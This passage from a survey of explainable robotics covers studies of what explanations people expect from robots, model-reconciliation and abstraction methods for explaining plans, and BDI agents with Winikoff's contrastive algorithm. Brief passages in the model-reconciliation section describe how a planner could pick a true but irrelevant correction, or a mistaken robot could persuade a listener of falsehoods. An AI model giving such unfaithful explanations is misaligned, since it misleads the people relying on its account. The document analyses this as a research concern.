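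People can express a mental state explicitly or leave it implied. "It saw that the fridge was empty" states what the robot perceived, while "the fridge was empty" gives the same reason but leaves the listener to infer that the robot had noticed. Kopecka and Such recorded this difference in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025). They recruited 180 people in Britain and showed each a picture of one of three household robots. On a published scale of human likeness that runs to 100, Toyota's Human Support Robot scores about 10, the small humanoid Nao about 46, and Nadine, which closely resembles a woman, about 97. Each participant read about ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect from it for each one, giving 1,800 explanations in total.

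Most of these explanations referred to mental capacities (64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine). Such references correlated weakly with the robots' human likeness (ρ = .18), and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They found no such correlation for perception, desire or thinking separately. People seldom expected a robot to cite a feeling (four explanations) or a choice between alternatives (two). Explanations that mentioned scanning or sensors, which Kopecka and Such did not count as mental, were most common for the Toyota robot.

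The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as mental because it implies perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it implies a desire. By the same rule, saying that the heating came on because the room was cold credits the thermostat with perception. The percentages are therefore better evidence that people expect a robot to give reasons than that they expect it to talk about its mind. This may help designers, because the hallway robot can give its reason by saying "there was someone in the hallway", without saying that it saw or knew anything.

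People may even prefer to avoid mental terms when describing robots. In an experiment by Fiala and colleagues, described in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019), participants could say that a robot "identified" the location of a box or that it "knew" the location, and they preferred "identified". Thellman and Ziemke also point out that someone may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms but deny, when asked directly, that it has a mind. This is not odd, since people also explain Donald Duck's behaviour by his anger without believing that he exists. According to *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025), few studies have set out to ask people whether they believe that the mental states they ascribe to robots are real.

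### Whether such explanations predict what a robot does

Dennett's test is whether ascribing beliefs and desires to a robot helps people predict its behaviour. Thellman and Ziemke distinguish this from whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, and which mental states people ascribe to them. In 2019 they called the usefulness of ascribing mental states to robots "largely unassessed"; researchers had mostly studied how people do it. For example, in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues developed a questionnaire to find out whether people explain a humanoid robot's behaviour in terms of mental states at all.

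They proposed assessing it with the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to work from what Sally believes and ignore where the marble is. A correct prediction is good evidence that someone has reasoned from a belief. If Sally's belief were true, they could predict correctly just from where the marble is.

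*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) adapted this task for Pepper, a humanoid robot, in four experiments with 155 people in all. Participants watched a video in which an experimenter put a ball into one of two baskets in front of the robot, drew a curtain between the robot and the baskets, and silently moved the ball to the other basket. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was. An eye-tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before it pointed, to show which basket they expected it to choose.

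With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 people who looked in advance expected the robot to choose the old basket, so they assumed it could not see through the cloth. With a transparent shower curtain, four expected the old basket and six the new one, so they disagreed about whether a robot can see through clear plastic.

Another version used baskets with noisy lids, so a person behind the blackout curtain could have heard the ball being moved from one to the other. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight people who looked in advance expected the robot to have worked out that the ball had moved, although the arm they name in their results would mean the opposite. They ran no version with a person behind the curtain, so their conclusion that people find it harder to track a robot's beliefs when its senses differ from ours rests on how well people would have done by assuming the robot was like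 a human.

Participants did learn by watching the robot. In the third experiment, the robot had unusual eyesight. It pointed to the right basket despite the blackout curtain, or to the wrong one despite the clear curtain. Correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, then stayed at around 70%.

In the fourth experiment, people who first read what the robot could or could not see and hear predicted correctly 63% of the time, against 44% for people who had read nothing. This difference could be due to chance (p = .106), and only the note about seeing through the blackout curtain had a reliable effect. The eye-tracker recorded an advance look in fewer than four trials out of ten, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, reading a sentence about the robot's sensors might help a newcomer to the hallway less than watching it go around a few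 people.

*Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) reports that some adults get even the standard task wrong when the main character in the Sally and Anne story is a robot. These adults may still be able to reason about beliefs. Someone who expects the robot to go straight to the box may assume that it has a camera in the room or can track the marble some other way, which would be true of some robots.

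People can also credit a robot with too much understanding. Thellman and de Graaf describe a survey in which another 155 people watched a person distract a Pepper robot and move a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen per cent of them said the robot did what it did next because it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have beliefs about people's intentions. People who made this error were less willing to accept an unfair offer from the robot in a later bargaining task.

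In these experiments, people seem to have had little trouble reasoning from a robot's beliefs to its actions, but they were often wrong, or disagreed, about what the robot believed. This suggests that explanations are most useful when they cover what the robot did or did not detect, and that its purpose may need explaining less often, especially when the listener set the task.

### What people ask robots

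If people mainly need to know what a robot detected, their questions should show it. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores, such as folding clothes or feeding a cat, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each scenario, they wrote four questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated how important it was that the robot could answer them, from 1 to 5. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second person re-sorted a sample of 96 and agreed on 79% of them.

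Questions about details of the task, such as what had gone into a salad, were the largest category, at 21.4% of the total. The table below shows the seven categories whose importance scores differed reliably from those of at least one other category. The scores account for some people rating everything higher than others do.

| Category | Example | Share of questions | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
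| Possible problems | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | 6.1% | 4.01 |
| How the robot knew something | "How does the robot know when the food is ready to be served?" | 6.4% | 3.95 |
| How well the task went | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" | 10.7% | 3.86 |
| Abilities | "Can you do that faster?" | 12.6% | 3.64 |
| Time | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" | 6.5% | 3.63 |
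| Why | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | 9.8% | 3.58 |
| Mental states | "Did you enjoy the task?" | 6.2% | 3.53 |

Fewer than one question in ten was a why-question, even though the instructions were to ask questions that would make the robot explain itself. People also rated why-questions and questions about mental states as the least important. At first sight, these findings seem to count against the idea that a robot should be ready to explain its actions by citing a belief and a desire.

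The categories understate the demand for reasons, though. "How did you decide where each toy should go when you clean up?" also asks for a reason, and so does a question about how the robot knew that the food was ready. Together with the why-questions, these two categories make up 21.6% of the total, about as much as questions about the details of the task. People also rated questions about how the robot knew something among the most important, which fits the trouble that Thellman and Ziemke's participants had working out what a robot can see.

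The scores were also low because most of the videos showed a robot doing its job properly. A few of the written reports included a mishap, such as a broken plate, but Wachowiak and colleagues left videos of robots making errors or breaking social rules for later work. People have little need to ask why a robot put eggs in the fridge, but they would probably rate the same question higher if they found the eggs in the oven.

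The questions also depended on what people had already seen. People asked about details of the task in 36% of their questions about the written reports but only 16% of those about the videos, because viewers could see the details for themselves. The 76 people with little experience of robots asked more about plain facts, while the other 24 asked more about possible problems and how the robot decides. About 28% of the why-questions named a foil, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?", and the robot would have to guess the foil for the rest.

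People asked robots about their feelings in 38 of the questions, but it isn't clear that they would want a robot to express emotions in reply. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute survey in which 61% of participants thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable.

A robot needs more than a log of what happened to answer many of these questions. The CoBots could search their records for how long an errand had taken, which would answer most of the questions about time. But a robot asked what it would do if it dropped a shirt has to predict its own behaviour in a situation it has not met. It could sometimes do this if its planner can be run again with a different input.

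### When people want an explanation, and what it should contain

The example of the eggs in the oven suggests that people want reasons mainly when a robot does something unexpected. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested this with a home assistant imagined as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that computes its decisions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Thirty-three students and academics read up to six short kitchen scenarios, each with an action that the reader probably would not expect. In a typical scenario, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The cups are on a table close by, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first.

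Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. If the model used the ratings as given, it implies about 42% of people who were not surprised at all would want an explanation, compared with about 89% of those who gave a 3. The estimate is rough because it comes from 120 answers by 33 people, and the analysis seems to have treated every answer as independent. The direction agrees with earlier work by Wachowiak and colleagues, which found, according to Wang and colleagues, that people expect an explanation after an error or something unexpected, but not after a routine success.

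Participants also rated six explanations of each action for usefulness, again from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

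For the robot at the dishwasher, the key fact is that the door is closed, and the explanation would add that the robot is going over to open it. Explanations that gave long lists of beliefs or intentions did worse, presumably because the reader had to find the relevant item. This supports Miller's point that people want one or two causes rather than all of them.

The overall goal scored low in the kitchen scenarios, whereas Gyevnar and colleagues' raters liked explanations that dealt with the car's goals, but the two groups knew different things. The kitchen user had given the order, so being told that the robot was clearing up was no help. Gyevnar's raters had not been told where the car was going. The best explanations in that study also linked the goal to something in the scene, as the answer about obeying the law and keeping pedestrians safe did. Both results fit Sakai and Nagai's definition,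 under which an explanation should supply whatever the listener lacks to arrive at the same plan. For example, if a hallway robot said only "I am delivering a book", almost nobody would understand why it turned left.

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two procedures for a BDI robot. The first determines when the robot explains an action. For each action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of the actions the user expects to come next. If the next action, b, is not in N(a), the robot explains b and adds it to the set so that it will not explain the same step twice.

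The robot uses the second procedure to choose what to say. It collects the conditions that led it to adopt its current plan and any larger plan that contains it. It then looks through its upcoming actions until it finds one that will change one of these conditions. The explanation consists of the conditions and the actions up to and including that one. In the kitchen example, the condition is the closed door, and the actions are going to the dishwasher and opening it.

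These procedures are simple enough to run inside an ordinary BDI program, and Wang and colleagues built a working version for a simulated household. They have not tested whether it picks out the moments that surprise people, and pairs of actions capture little of what someone expects. For the hallway robot, driving forward and then turning left is the same pair whether the hallway is blocked or empty, but an onlooker would be puzzled only if it looked empty. The robot would also never explain a left turn again after explaining it once.

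### What videos and written scenarios leave out

None of these studies measured how hard it is to explain a robot's behaviour. That would require comparing robots with people on measures such as the time an explainer needs or the mistakes a listener makes afterwards. Thellman and colleagues did compare a robot with a person, but they asked how plausible various causes were, and people can find a cause plausible even when it is wrong.

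In most of the studies, the machine itself could not have provided a true explanation of its behaviour. The blue car followed a path in animation software, so no planner had weighed the pedestrians against the delay. Thellman and Ziemke's Pepper robot could not see the baskets, with or without a curtain. Wachowiak and colleagues took their videos from public demonstrations, and in some of these a person was controlling the robot remotely. If a viewer asked such a robot how it knew that the food was ready, the true answer might be that its operator could see the pan.

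This hardly matters for studying listeners, and it has advantages. Every participant sees the same behaviour, and researchers can show them robots that would be expensive or dangerous to bring into a laboratory. The results are good evidence that people readily understand a machine's behaviour in terms of goals and perceptions. They also give designers some idea of which facts to select for an explanation. But they don't show how to turn costs and trajectories into a reason that is true of the robot, which is a difficult step.

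These studies also capture people's first impressions of machines in familiar settings. Most participants had never encountered the robot before, and Thellman and Ziemke's experiment suggests that watching it for a few minutes can change what people expect of it. Nearly everyone knows how traffic and kitchens work, so participants could often guess the reason for a machine's behaviour from the scene alone. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that other kinds of explanation might work better in a warehouse or a computer network, where most people could not guess the reason.

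Also, most of the ratings measured how good an explanation seemed. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether the explanations their raters preferred would help anyone predict what the car does next, which is the test Langley and colleagues proposed. Researchers could run this test with a robot whose program they know. They would give people different explanations of one decision, change the scene, for instance by replacing the person with a cardboard box, and ask what the robot will do. They would first need a way to produce explanations from the robot's own plans.

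## Turning routes and plans into sentences at the right level of detail

A program that uses a robot's plans to explain its behaviour must decide how much to report and in what words. Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon worked on this problem with its CoBot robots, which had driven more than 1,000 km by 2016, often out of their developers' sight. Marquart (2016) reports in *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* that a developer might expect a long account of a trip that includes battery levels, while a visitor might only want to know how long it takes to get from one office to another.

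### Describing one route in several ways

A CoBot plans its route as a series of points, each with coordinates, a floor and a building. Straight lines of known length and travel time connect them. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, labelled points on the map with names such as "office 7416" and wrote a program that turns a route into English. It has three settings, which together make up what they call the verbalization space:

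- Abstraction determines the vocabulary. Level 1 uses raw coordinates, level 2 uses angles, distances and times, level 3 uses left and right turns, and level 4 uses rooms, corridors and other landmarks.
- Locality determines how much of the route to cover, which can be all of it, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark.
- Specificity determines how many details to give, from a single overall statement to one for every stretch of the route.

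The table below shows three reports of a trip from office 3201 to office 7416. Rosenthal and colleagues give the first two as examples, and their sentence templates would produce something like the third.

| Settings | Report |
|---|---|
| Level 4, whole route, every stretch | Seven short statements covering the office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, the kitchen, another corridor and the destination |
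| Level 2, seventh floor only, overall statement | "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor" |
| Level 4, whole route, overall statement | "I started from office 3201, then I reached office 7416" |

Rosenthal and colleagues ran all 36 combinations of settings on 24 routes. The most detailed reports averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the overall statements averaged between 10 and 18. The researchers did not test whether anyone found the reports useful.

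All three reports are true because the program works them out from the same route. "I passed the kitchen" is as reliable as a pair of coordinates if the label on the map is right, despite the theoretical argument that a high-level description may be false. Somebody translated the coordinates in advance by labelling the kitchen. However, the reports only cover what the robot did. Rosenthal and colleagues mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late, but their templates don't include a reason or a foil.

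*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) varied the detail in reasons for a vehicle's behaviour rather than in descriptions of its route. An expert watched recordings of underwater vehicles and suggested aloud reasons for their behaviour, which the researchers turned into a decision tree. If an operator asked why a vehicle was spiralling up, a brief answer would be that it was getting a GPS fix. A detailed answer would add that it was doing so before a survey to improve the data.

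Twenty-one people who worked on such vehicles watched videos of these exchanges, in three groups of seven. Those who saw several briefly worded reasons rated the explanations highest for helping them understand what the vehicle was doing, with an average of 6.1 out of 7. The averages were 5.6 for several detailed reasons and 5.2 for one detailed reason. The participants were rating their own understanding, which nobody tested. They were also experts who presumably knew what a GPS fix is for, so they would have learned little from the extra detail, which a newcomer might have needed.

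### Correcting the listener's picture of the task

How much to say therefore depends on what the listener already knows. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) builds this into the definition of an explanation. As in Sakai and Nagai's later definition, the robot has to change the listener's picture of the task until the plan makes sense. The paper shows how to compute the fewest corrections that achieve this.

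A model M of a task consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions, each with a cost, effects and preconditions (the things that must be true before the robot can do it). Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, which is infinite if the plan does not reach the goal. Let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot has a model Mᴿ, the listener has a model Mᴴ, and the robot's plan π* is the cheapest in its own model:

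C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ).

The plan needs explaining if the listener's model contains a cheaper one, so that C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ).

Chakraborti and colleagues then write each model as a set of single facts, Γ(M). A correction adds one fact from the robot's model to the listener's, or removes one that the robot's model lacks. Together the corrections turn Mᴴ into a new model M̂. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is now the cheapest one:

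C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂).

The minimally complete explanation is the complete explanation with the fewest corrections. It minimises |Γ(M̂) Δ Γ(Mᴴ)|, the number of facts that are in only one of the two sets.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will expect it to pick up a block and drive off, and will wonder why it tucks in its arm first. The robot's model differs from theirs in several ways, but telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the behaviour.

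The program finds such corrections by starting from the listener's model, trying changes to it, and solving the planning problem again after each one. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this on standard planning problems, making the listeners' models by deleting random parts of the robot's. In two of the three sets of problems, one to three corrections were enough to explain a plan when the models differed in ten places. In the third, the models differed in five places and explaining a plan took four or five corrections. The search can also be slow. On one problem, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

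### An example with two routes

Suppose a robot has to take a book from an office to a lab. All figures in this example are invented. The short route, up a ramp and through a fire door, takes 40 seconds, while the long route around an atrium takes 65. The fire door is shut and the robot cannot open doors, so it takes the long route. Someone who knows that the door is shut, but assumes the robot can open it, asks, "Why didn't you take the short route?" Their model differs from the robot's in four places.

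| Fact | Robot's model | Listener's model |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the long route | 65 seconds | 90 seconds |
| The robot needs the fire door to be open already | Yes | No |
| The robot needs at least 20% battery for the ramp | Yes | No |
| The battery is at least 20% full | Yes | No |

In the listener's model, the short route takes 40 seconds and the long one takes 90. Correcting the long route's time to 65 seconds isn't enough, because the short route still seems faster. If the robot says "I can only go through the fire door when it is already open", the listener will see that the short route is impossible and that the long one is the best plan. They will still think the long route takes 90 seconds, but this no longer affects which route they think is best.

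The robot could also give an explanation of the same length by saying, "I need at least 20% battery to climb the ramp." This is true, and a listener who thinks the battery is nearly empty will again conclude that the short route is impossible. It therefore counts as a minimally complete explanation, although the battery had nothing to do with the robot's choice. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the robot's model, and they warn that a planner without this restriction could deceive people. This example shows that the restriction does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

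They also define a stricter kind of explanation that would exclude the one about the ramp. An explanation is monotonic if the plan remains optimal no matter what further corrections the listener receives. The ramp explanation fails when the listener learns that the battery is 60% full, but the one about the door still holds. Monotonic explanations can take much longer to find. On one set of test problems, the program needed more than half an hour to find each monotonic explanation, compared with less than two minutes for a minimally complete one.

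People may prefer some explanations to others even when all of them meet the same formal standard. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently. The robot therefore can't choose which explanation to offer just by counting corrections.

### Listeners who have overlooked something

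The listener in this example had some false beliefs, but often people have just not thought about some aspect of the task. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, treat such a listener's model as the robot's model with some state variables missing. A state variable is a fact that can be true or false, such as whether the fire door is open. Without this variable, the listener's model has no condition about the door, so the short route seems to work. Any plan that works in the robot's model also works in the listener's coarser model, but a plan that works in the coarser model may fail in the robot's.

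Deleting variables from the robot's full model produces a lattice of models, with the full model at the bottom and the coarsest at the top. A link joins any two models that differ by one variable. The robot doesn't know which of these models the listener has, but the listener's foil is a clue, because it must work in the listener's model.

An explanation is a set of variables E = {p₁, p₂, …, pₙ} to restore to the listener's model Mᴴ, which produces the model γ(Mᴴ, E). The explanation succeeds if every foil fails to reach the goal in the resulting model. Restoring a variable can only add restrictions, so an explanation that rules out a foil for the least informed listener also rules it out for anyone who knows more. The program can therefore work from the coarsest models in which the foil succeeds.

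In the book example, suppose the listener has no false beliefs but may have overlooked the fire door, the battery or both.

| Variables in the listener's model | Does the short route work? |
|---|---|
| Neither | Yes |
| Battery only | Yes |
| Fire door only | No |
| Both (the robot's model) | No |

The listener suggested the short route, so they must have overlooked the door. The program starts from the model with neither variable. Restoring the battery variable makes no difference, because the battery is 60% full. Restoring the fire door variable makes the short route fail, so the explanation is the single variable "fire door open", which the robot could express as "The fire door is shut, and I can't open it." This method cannot produce the misleading answer about the ramp, because each restored variable comes with its true value.

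The search is harder when there are many variables and several foils. Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Sreedharan and colleagues also tried a faster, approximate search, which repeatedly restores the variable that rules out the most remaining foils for the amount of information it adds. On planetary rover test problems with four foils, this took 49 seconds on average instead of 204, and its explanations contained about 5% more information. For a single foil, the shortest explanation made fewer than four changes to the listener's model, while explaining every missing variable made about 169.

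They also demonstrated the idea on a Fetch robot that was putting away groceries and needed a person's help to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. If a novice asks why the robot didn't finish the job itself, it explains that it could not reach the shelf. If an expert suggests gripping the jar lower down, it explains that this grip would make it hit the table. The robot can choose the level of abstraction based on the question, without first asking people how much they know.

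### When the alternative would have worked

The foil in the book example was impossible, but people also ask about alternatives that are possible but worse. Suppose the fire door opens by itself but takes a minute, which brings the short route to 100 seconds. The 2018 lattice method cannot produce an explanation here, because the short route still reaches the lab. Model reconciliation can, by correcting the time for the short route.

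Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, describe a way to use abstraction here too. A program solves the problem as it stands, then solves it again with the listener's alternative as a requirement, and looks for a detail that accounts for the difference in cost. To test a detail, it removes it from both problems and checks whether the costs come closer together. If c and c′ are the two costs before the removal, and d and d′ are the costs afterwards, the degree of convergence is

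1 − |d − d′| / |c − c′|.

A value of 1 means the detail accounts for the whole difference. The degree of perturbation, |c − d| / c, measures how much the removal disturbs the robot's original plan.

In the book example, c is 65 seconds and c′ is 100. Without the slow door, the short route takes 40 seconds and is the best solution to both problems, so the convergence is 1 and the door explains the whole difference. But the perturbation is 25/65, or about 0.38, because the robot would now take the short route too.

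Krarup and colleagues expected people to prefer causes with a perturbation of zero. This would be a poor requirement for questions about short cuts, because the person asking wants to know what stopped the robot from taking a better route, and removing that cause is bound to change the robot's plan.

Krarup and colleagues asked 20 people to explain why one plan was worse than another, or why a problem had become impossible, in tasks involving delivery trucks, satellites, building houses and a rover. People did use abstractions. For example, one participant pointed out that the rover could transmit its data only where its lander was visible, a condition that a program could remove and test. This supports the general approach, but the researchers note that current programs search through possible abstractions without regard to which ones people find natural.

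Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, also compare two plans, but they use logical rules to find the differences, which they then present as a story. This is closer to the CoBots' narration, with a foil added.

### When the robot does not know its listener

Model reconciliation requires the robot to have the listener's model, in the same formal language as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that a robot would in practice have to learn the listener's model. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) consider the requirement unrealistic for robots that help disabled people, because these users would have to spell out everything they believe about their surroundings.

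Their robot, a wheelchair with an arm, instead uses a language model to infer the disagreement from the user's question. If the user asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", the program checks whether the robot has any information about such an object, whether the robot can grasp it now, whether the robot has located one nearby, and whether a precondition is missing. It then reports the first mismatch. In tests on a simulated copy of the robot, it was right every time about objects the robot had failed to locate, and 79% of the time about missing preconditions. A similar language model given only the camera image and some general background did considerably worse.

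The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot will change its model. Chakraborti and colleagues had mentioned this possibility, but their method corrects only the listener. When the robot is mistaken, it will therefore try to convince the listener of something false, even if its explanation is faithful to its model.

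A listener's knowledge also changes over time. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a kitchen robot that shortens its explanations according to what the user already knows about it. The tests used synthetic data, so we don't yet know whether real users remember what the robot told them earlier.

Someone may also have all the relevant facts and still fail to see what follows from them. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the listener can plan as well as the robot. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) drops this assumption. Their example is a robot chef that says it can't bake a cake. Its full model includes the movements of its arm and the chance that things will slip, but even without these complications it couldn't bake the cake, because it has no whisk. The program therefore presents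 a simpler model in which mixing batter requires a whisk, and shows the user an attempt that fails at that step. The simpler model can leave out other difficulties, but it must not make an impossible task possible. The same framework covers questions about cost, which the 2018 method did not.

### Where the words come from

These methods choose among facts that someone has already put in suitable terms. The grocery robot could tell a novice that the shelf was out of reach because Sreedharan and colleagues had combined two geometric conditions into one called "reachable". Less suitable terms caused errors for Besch and colleagues, whose robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. A small dictionary of such names raised accuracy for missing preconditions from 79% to 92%.

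The hallway robot would be a bigger problem for model reconciliation. If a listener's model gave nearness to obstacles a weight of 2, the method could return the correction "the weight is 4". This would make the left turn optimal in the listener's model, but nobody who asks a robot about its turn has a model with numerical weights. For the method to help, someone would first have to translate the weights and scores into statements about obstacles and detours.

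The test for a complete explanation is also difficult to apply to movement, because it refers to the best plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices with quantities that change continuously, such as speed. No program can therefore find the best plan in every such case. The hallway robot's planner doesn't try to, and only picks the best of the trajectories it generates. Its choice may not be optimal even in the robot's own model, in which case telling the listener everything would not make it look optimal.

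Many robots also have no single model that covers everything they do. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave a home robot a separate explanation program for each of five modules, such as navigation and task planning, and a selector that chooses which program to use. If the robot fails to fetch something because it is plugged into its charger, the navigation program explains that the robot can't move while charging. In 20 situations with varied tasks and questions, 93% of the 180 explanations gave the right cause and nothing false, compared with 66% for a single language model given all the same information.

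Merging the answers from all five programs did no better, at 67%, mostly because the merged answers included false statements. In the charging example, the merged answer correctly gave the charger as the cause but also included the false claim that the robot's plan had been wrong. So extra detail can make an explanation less accurate as well as harder to follow.

The selector first checks whether the plan is invalid or a module has failed, which simplifies the choice in many of these situations. When it finds neither, it has to rely on the wording of the question. Love and colleagues report only one wrong choice. The planner had left out a trip to the living room, and someone asked why the robot hadn't gone there. The selector consulted the navigation module, which had no record of a problem because it had never received a command to go there.

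## Robots whose decisions are made from beliefs and goals

The hallway robot is hard to explain because its planner uses penalties and weights, which someone has to translate into a belief and a desire afterwards. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, like the kitchen robot that Wang and colleagues simulated, makes decisions using stored items that correspond to beliefs and goals. If the robot reports the items it used, its explanation will be familiar to people and faithful to how it made the decision. BDI agents are therefore the strongest support for the view that a robot can be as easy to explain as a person.

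### How a BDI agent decides

The philosopher Michael Bratman used terms from folk psychology to describe people as planning agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) recounts that Rao and Georgeff then gave these terms exact logical definitions, which many programming tools follow. An agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) notes that this information may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

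The programmer also writes a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, give the code for a household robot that fetches beer. Its plans for the goal "the owner has a beer" include these:

- If the robot is not at the fridge, move towards the fridge.
- If it is at the fridge and believes there is beer inside, open the fridge and take one.
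- If it is at the fridge and believes there is no beer inside, order five.

When the owner asks for a beer, the robot adopts the goal and finds the plans that this goal triggers. It discards any plan whose condition isn't satisfied by its beliefs, and commits to one of the rest. A step in a plan can itself be a goal, and the robot then chooses a plan for it in the same way.

Suppose the robot orders beer and explains, "There was no beer in the fridge." An engineer can check this explanation by changing that belief and seeing whether the robot now opens the fridge. The program consulted an entry recording that there was no beer, so nobody had to work out whether some number amounted to that belief. Philosophers may doubt that the entry is a belief like a person's, but the explanation is true of the program either way.

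### Goals and choices as a tree

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for producing such explanations. The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree, which sets out the ways an agent can achieve a goal. An action in the tree has a name, a precondition that must be true before the agent can do it, and a postcondition that is true afterwards. A goal has a name, a type and at least one child. Each child is an action or another goal, and may have a condition.

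There are two broad types of goal. A "do all" goal requires the agent to complete every child, sometimes in a fixed order, while a "choose one" goal requires it to complete a single child whose condition is true. Some "choose one" goals also require the agent to take the first available child in a set order, and others have mutually exclusive conditions.

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and its machine needs a staff card. A colleague called Ann has a better machine in her office, and a shop sells good coffee at a price. In plain English, the tree looks like this:

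- Get coffee (choose one)
  - If a staff card is available: get kitchen coffee (do all, in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - If the agent has its own card: get own card
      - If a colleague is available: get a colleague's card
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the kitchen machine
  - If Ann is in her office: get office coffee (do all, in order)
    - Go to the office
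    - Get a pod
    - Get coffee from Ann's machine
  - If the agent has money: get shop coffee (do all, in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee at the shop

### Six reasons for getting a card

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It also had money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

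To answer this, Winikoff's algorithm collects beliefs, desires and preferences, which correspond to Malle's three kinds of reason:

- Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The algorithm leaves out "choose one" goals, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
- Beliefs include the preconditions of the action and of any earlier actions, unless the agent's own earlier actions had made them true. They also include the conditions on the action and on the goals above it, and the failed conditions of options that the agent could not choose.
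- Preferences come from options that were available but not taken. The algorithm infers that the agent preferred the option it chose.

The full answer contains six factors.

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | A goal above the action |
| I had my own card | The action's condition and precondition |
| A staff card was available | The condition on getting kitchen coffee |
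| Ann was not in her office | The failed condition on getting office coffee |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | An available option when choosing a card |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | An available option when choosing a coffee |

All six are true of the decision, but they make a long answer, and the person may have wondered only why the agent did not borrow a card. If the person asks "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the algorithm can filter out everything that does not bear on that choice.

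Let A(X) be the set of goals above the action X, let F be the foil, and let c be the lowest goal that is above both. The algorithm now takes desires and goal conditions only from

A(X) \ A(F),

the goals above X that are not also above F. It takes failed options and preferences from

(A(X) \ A(F)) ∪ {c},

because c is the goal at which the agent chose between X and F. The same three goals are above both cards, so A(X) \ A(F) is empty, and c is "get a staff card". Four factors therefore drop out:

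- "I wanted kitchen coffee", because this goal is above both cards;
- "A staff card was available", because this is a condition on that same shared goal;
- "Ann was not in her office", because this option failed at "get coffee", which is higher in the tree than c;
- "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee", because the agent made this choice at "get coffee" too.

Another rule drops the preconditions of earlier actions, because someone who asks about X has presumably accepted everything the agent did before it. The rule changes nothing here because getting the card was the agent's first action. The remaining answer is "I had my own card, and I preferred it to a colleague's."

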